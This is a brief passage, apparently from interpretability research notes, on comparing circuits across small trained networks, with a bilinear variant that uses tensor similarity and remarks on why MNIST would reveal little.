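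Training the networks takes little compute, so most of the effort would go into finding and comparing circuits. A failure to find counterparts would need checking, because a small network might spread one feature over several filters. A bilinear version of the series would avoid part of this problem, because tensor similarity compares what whole networks compute, regardless of how the computation is divided among their units.

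The same experiment would reveal little on MNIST, because there might be too few digits left to compare after excluding bad labels and random differences between training runs.
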